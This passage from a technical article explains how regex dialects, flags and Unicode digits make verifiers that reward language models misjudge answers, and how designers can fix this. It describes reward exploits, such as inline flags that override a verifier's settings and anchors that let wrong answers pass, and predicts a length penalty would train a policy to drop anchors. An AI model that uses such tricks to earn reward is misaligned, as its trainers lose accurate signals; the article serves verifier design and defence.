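Flags are settings that change how the engine interprets an expression. The verifier can set them, but in Python the answer can also set them by starting with a question mark and one or more letters in parentheses, as in `(?i)`.

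| Flag | Effect |
|---|---|
| `(?i)` | capitals and lowercase letters count as the same |
| `(?m)` | `^` and `$` also match at the start and end of each line |
| `(?s)` | the dot also matches a line break |
| `(?x)` | spaces in the expression have no meaning, and # starts a comment |
| `(?a)` | classes such as `\d` and `\w` cover only ASCII characters |

A flag that the prompt doesn't mention can make a correct answer fail. If the verifier ignores case, `[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{4}` accepts ab1234 and scores 5/6.

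A flag can also help a wrong answer pass a check on the answer's text. Suppose a verifier uses search and requires every answer to contain both anchors. The expression `(?m)^[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{4}$` meets this requirement but accepts any text that has an order number on a line of its own.

Setting the flags from outside doesn't prevent this, because an answer can change them for part of the expression. `(?-i:...)` restores case sensitivity inside the group, and `(?u:\d)` matches non-ASCII digits even if the verifier has set the ASCII flag. A verifier with fixed rules therefore has to reject inline flags.

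A verifier that allows inline flags should handle them correctly. Since Python 3.11, a flag for the whole expression has to come at the very start, so a correct answer such as `(?a)[A-Z]{2}\d{4}` stops compiling if the verifier puts `^(?:` in front of it.

### Digits from other scripts

When Python matches text without the ASCII flag, `\d` accepts any decimal digit in Unicode, the standard list of characters for the world's writing systems. So `[A-Z]{2}\d{4}` accepts AB१२३४, which ends in four Devanagari digits. Unicode has more than 60 sets of ten digits, so this expression accepts over 12 million times as many strings as `[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{4}`. Earlier sections treated the two expressions as equivalent, which is true only for strings of the 95 printable characters used there. A length penalty favours the `\d` version because it is shorter.

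The extra strings may be harmless in a Python program, because Python's `int` function converts १२३४ to 1234. They could still cause errors in a database or another program that expects ASCII digits.

Most of the tests described so far would miss this difference. Random printable strings and one-character edits of them never contain a Devanagari digit. Even an exact equivalence test misses it if the program that builds the DFA treats `\d` as `[0-9]`, because the test is exact only for the dialect that program implements.

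### One expression in four settings

In Ruby, `^` and `$` always match at the start and end of each line, as Regular-Expressions.info's *Quick Start* explains. *Regexp anchors in Ruby* (2013) gives an example with security implications, in which the pattern `^username$` accepts the text "some injection" followed by a line break and "username". The anchors for the whole string are `\A` and `\z`. By default, Ruby's matching functions look for a match anywhere in the string, and the manual page *Regexp* shows `hay` matching "haystack".

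The table shows how `^[A-Z]{2}\d{4}$`, an ordinary attempt to match the order number, behaves in four settings. JavaScript's `test` also searches within the string, but without the multiline flag its `$` matches only at the very end, and its `\d` matches only 0 to 9.

| String | Python, search | Python, full match | JavaScript | Ruby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB1234 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
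| AB1234, line break | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| x, line break, AB1234 | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| AB१२३४ | accept | accept | reject | reject |

Only JavaScript gives the intended verdict on all four strings. The expression is the same in every column, so whether it should earn a reward depends entirely on where it will run.

JSON Schema, a format for describing which JSON data are valid, also accepts a match anywhere in the string. Its `pattern` keyword accepts xxaayy for `a+`, so an order-number rule without anchors would accept xAB1234567. The official guide, JSON Schema's *Regular Expressions*, specifies JavaScript's syntax but recommends using only a subset, because the complete syntax is not widely supported.

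In the bug report *JSON Schema validation fails*, a user's pattern worked in an online regex tester, but the validator rejected it as invalid JavaScript syntax. The pattern ends with a lookbehind, which JavaScript has supported since 2018. The validator was probably out of date, since a comment on the report mentions a proposed update for the newer syntax that nobody had accepted.

### Half a million regexes in eight languages

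*Why Aren't Regular Expressions a Lingua Franca?* (Davis, Michael and colleagues, 2021), first presented in 2019, reports the largest measurement of such differences. Davis, Michael and colleagues collected 537,806 different regexes from 193,524 software projects in JavaScript, Java, PHP, Python, Ruby, Go, Perl and Rust, and tried each regex in all eight languages. About 76% compiled in every language. Excluding Rust, 88% compiled in every language.

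To find differences in meaning, the researchers used five string generators, including MutRex and EGRET. They asked each generator for up to 10,000 strings per regex within ten seconds and obtained a median of 2,410. They then ran a search with default flags in every language that could compile the regex and compared the results.

| Difference found | Share of regexes |
|---|---|
| Any difference in results | 15.4% |
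| Match in one language, no match in another | 8.1% |
| Same verdict, different part of the string matched | 4.2% |
| Same part matched, different text stored in groups | 7.5% |

The last three figures add up to more than 15.4% because one regex can show several kinds of difference. The relevant figure for a verifier that only checks whether a string matches is 8.1%. That could be too low, because a difference counts only if one of the generated strings reveals it. But a verifier that uses full match would avoid some differences that appear in a search.

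Many of the differences come from notation that compiles in several languages but has different meanings:

| Notation | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `\h` | a space or tab in Java, PHP and Perl | a hexadecimal digit in Ruby |
| `[[:digit:]]` | a digit in PHP, Ruby, Go, Perl and Rust | a different character class in JavaScript, Java and Python |
| `\A` and `\Z` | anchors in Java, PHP, Python, Ruby and Perl | the letters A and Z in JavaScript |
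| `a++` | a repetition that never gives characters back in Java, PHP, Ruby and Perl | an ordinary repetition in Rust |

For example, `[A-Z]{2}[[:digit:]]{4}` is a correct answer in Ruby. In Python, `[[:digit:]]{4}` matches one character from the set `[`, `:`, `d`, `i`, `g` and `t`, followed by four closing brackets, so the full expression accepts `ABd]]]]` but no order number.

Reading the manuals would not have been enough to predict such results, because more than half of the unusual behaviours that Davis and colleagues identified were missing from the relevant language's documentation. Developers often don't expect these behaviours. In a survey of 158 professionals, 94% reused regexes, and 47% designed them without considering the language.

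To compare speed, the researchers used detectors to find strings that might make a regex slow, then tested those strings in each language. They counted a regex as slow if a match took more than ten seconds. About 10% of the regexes differed in their worst-case behaviour between languages. JavaScript, Java, Python and Ruby each had over 1,000 regexes with exponential matching times, Perl had 227, and PHP, Go and Rust had none. Moving a regex from Rust to JavaScript made its worst case slower 8% of the time.

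These figures describe old software, such as Python 3.5 and Ruby 2.3. In Python 3.5, `a++` was a syntax error, but since version 3.11 it has meant the same as in Java. *Demystifying Regular Expression Bugs* (2021), a study of how developers fix regex faults, also lists new language versions as a source of bugs, because they change flags, functions and performance.

Nobody appears to have repeated the count with current versions or done it for regexes written by language models. In the closest recent work, *Towards the Systematic Testing of Regular Expression Engines*, Çakar, Lee and Davis (2026) reviewed 22 engines and found that they still have no common specification. Half of the engines' developers test them by comparing results with another engine, and these tests raise false alarms when two dialects differ on purpose. A verifier that runs an answer in one engine and its reference in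 another would have the same problem.

### Exploits and honest mismatches

An exploit is an expression that earns a reward despite being wrong in every dialect the task could be referring to, such as the answer with unpaired parentheses. In a dialect mismatch, the model writes an expression that is correct in one dialect, but the verifier runs it in another. Both lead to a wrong reward, but they need different fixes because a stricter verifier stops exploits and can make mismatches more common.

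Some dialect mismatches raise no error because the expression still compiles. In the notation of the SemRegex experiments, `&` means "and", so `([AEIOU].*)&(.*X)` is a correct regex for lines that start with an uppercase vowel and end with X. In Python, `&` is an ordinary character, so the same expression accepts `A&X` and rejects `AX`.

Dialects also differ, without raising an error, in how they treat a backreference to a group that has not matched anything. It fails in Python, Java, .NET and PCRE2 but matches the empty string in JavaScript, as *On the computational complexity of JavaScript regex matching* explains. When the whole string must match, `(x)?[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{4}\1` accepts every order number in JavaScript and none in Python.

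If a verifier repeatedly rejects correct answers in one dialect, the model will learn to write in the verifier's dialect instead. This is useful for users who have the same regex engine as the verifier, but for other users, training makes the regexes worse even as the reward improves.

Training with a length penalty would probably teach a policy to drop anchors. Under full matching, `^[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{4}$` and `[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{4}` get the same verdict on every string, but the second is two characters shorter. In a GRPO group where seven correct answers have anchors and one doesn't, the length penalty alone gives the unanchored answer an advantage of +2.65. Someone who pasted that answer into a JSON Schema would have a rule that accepts xAB1234567. The prediction about training comes from the reward formula, and no training experiment appears to have tested it.

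### Fixing the dialect

The prompt should name the language, its version and the function that will run the regex, for example "Python 3.14, `re.fullmatch`, no flags". Specifying these details prevents most accidental mismatches. The verifier should then compile the unchanged answer in that version and run it with the same function and flags. Substituting a faster engine is risky. RE2, for example, treats `\d` as 0 to 9 and `$` as the very end of the text, so testing with it would hide both faults from a designer whose users run Python.

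The test also needs strings on which the dialects disagree. For the order number, five extra negatives cover the cases above:

| Added negative | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|
| AB12345 | no anchor at the end |
| xAB1234 | no anchor at the start |
| AB1234, line break | `$` that allows a final line break |
| x, line break, AB1234 | anchors that match at every line |
| AB१२३४ | `\d` that matches digits from other scripts |

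These negatives are fair only if the prompt makes clear that they shouldn't match. "Four digits" doesn't clearly exclude Devanagari digits, so the prompt should specify the digits 0 to 9 or include such a string among its examples. Otherwise the verifier would mark a reasonable answer wrong.

Some tasks have no single target language because their users work in many. Davis and colleagues released programs that run a regex in several languages, and a verifier could use them to reward only answers that give the right verdicts in every language. This would reject many good answers, since a quarter of the regexes in their collection failed to compile in at least one language. A prompt that limits answers to a portable subset of regex syntax, like the one JSON Schema recommends, would reduce the number of good answers rejected.

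Before training starts, the designer can run the reference regex through the finished verifier. If it doesn't get full marks, the function, flags or dialect must be wrong. A verifier that used search would fail this check on the printed Reasoning Core example, giving the reference regex 12/15. The check can't reveal gaps that only affect wrong answers, so the designer should also submit some answers written to exploit them, such as the one with unpaired parentheses.
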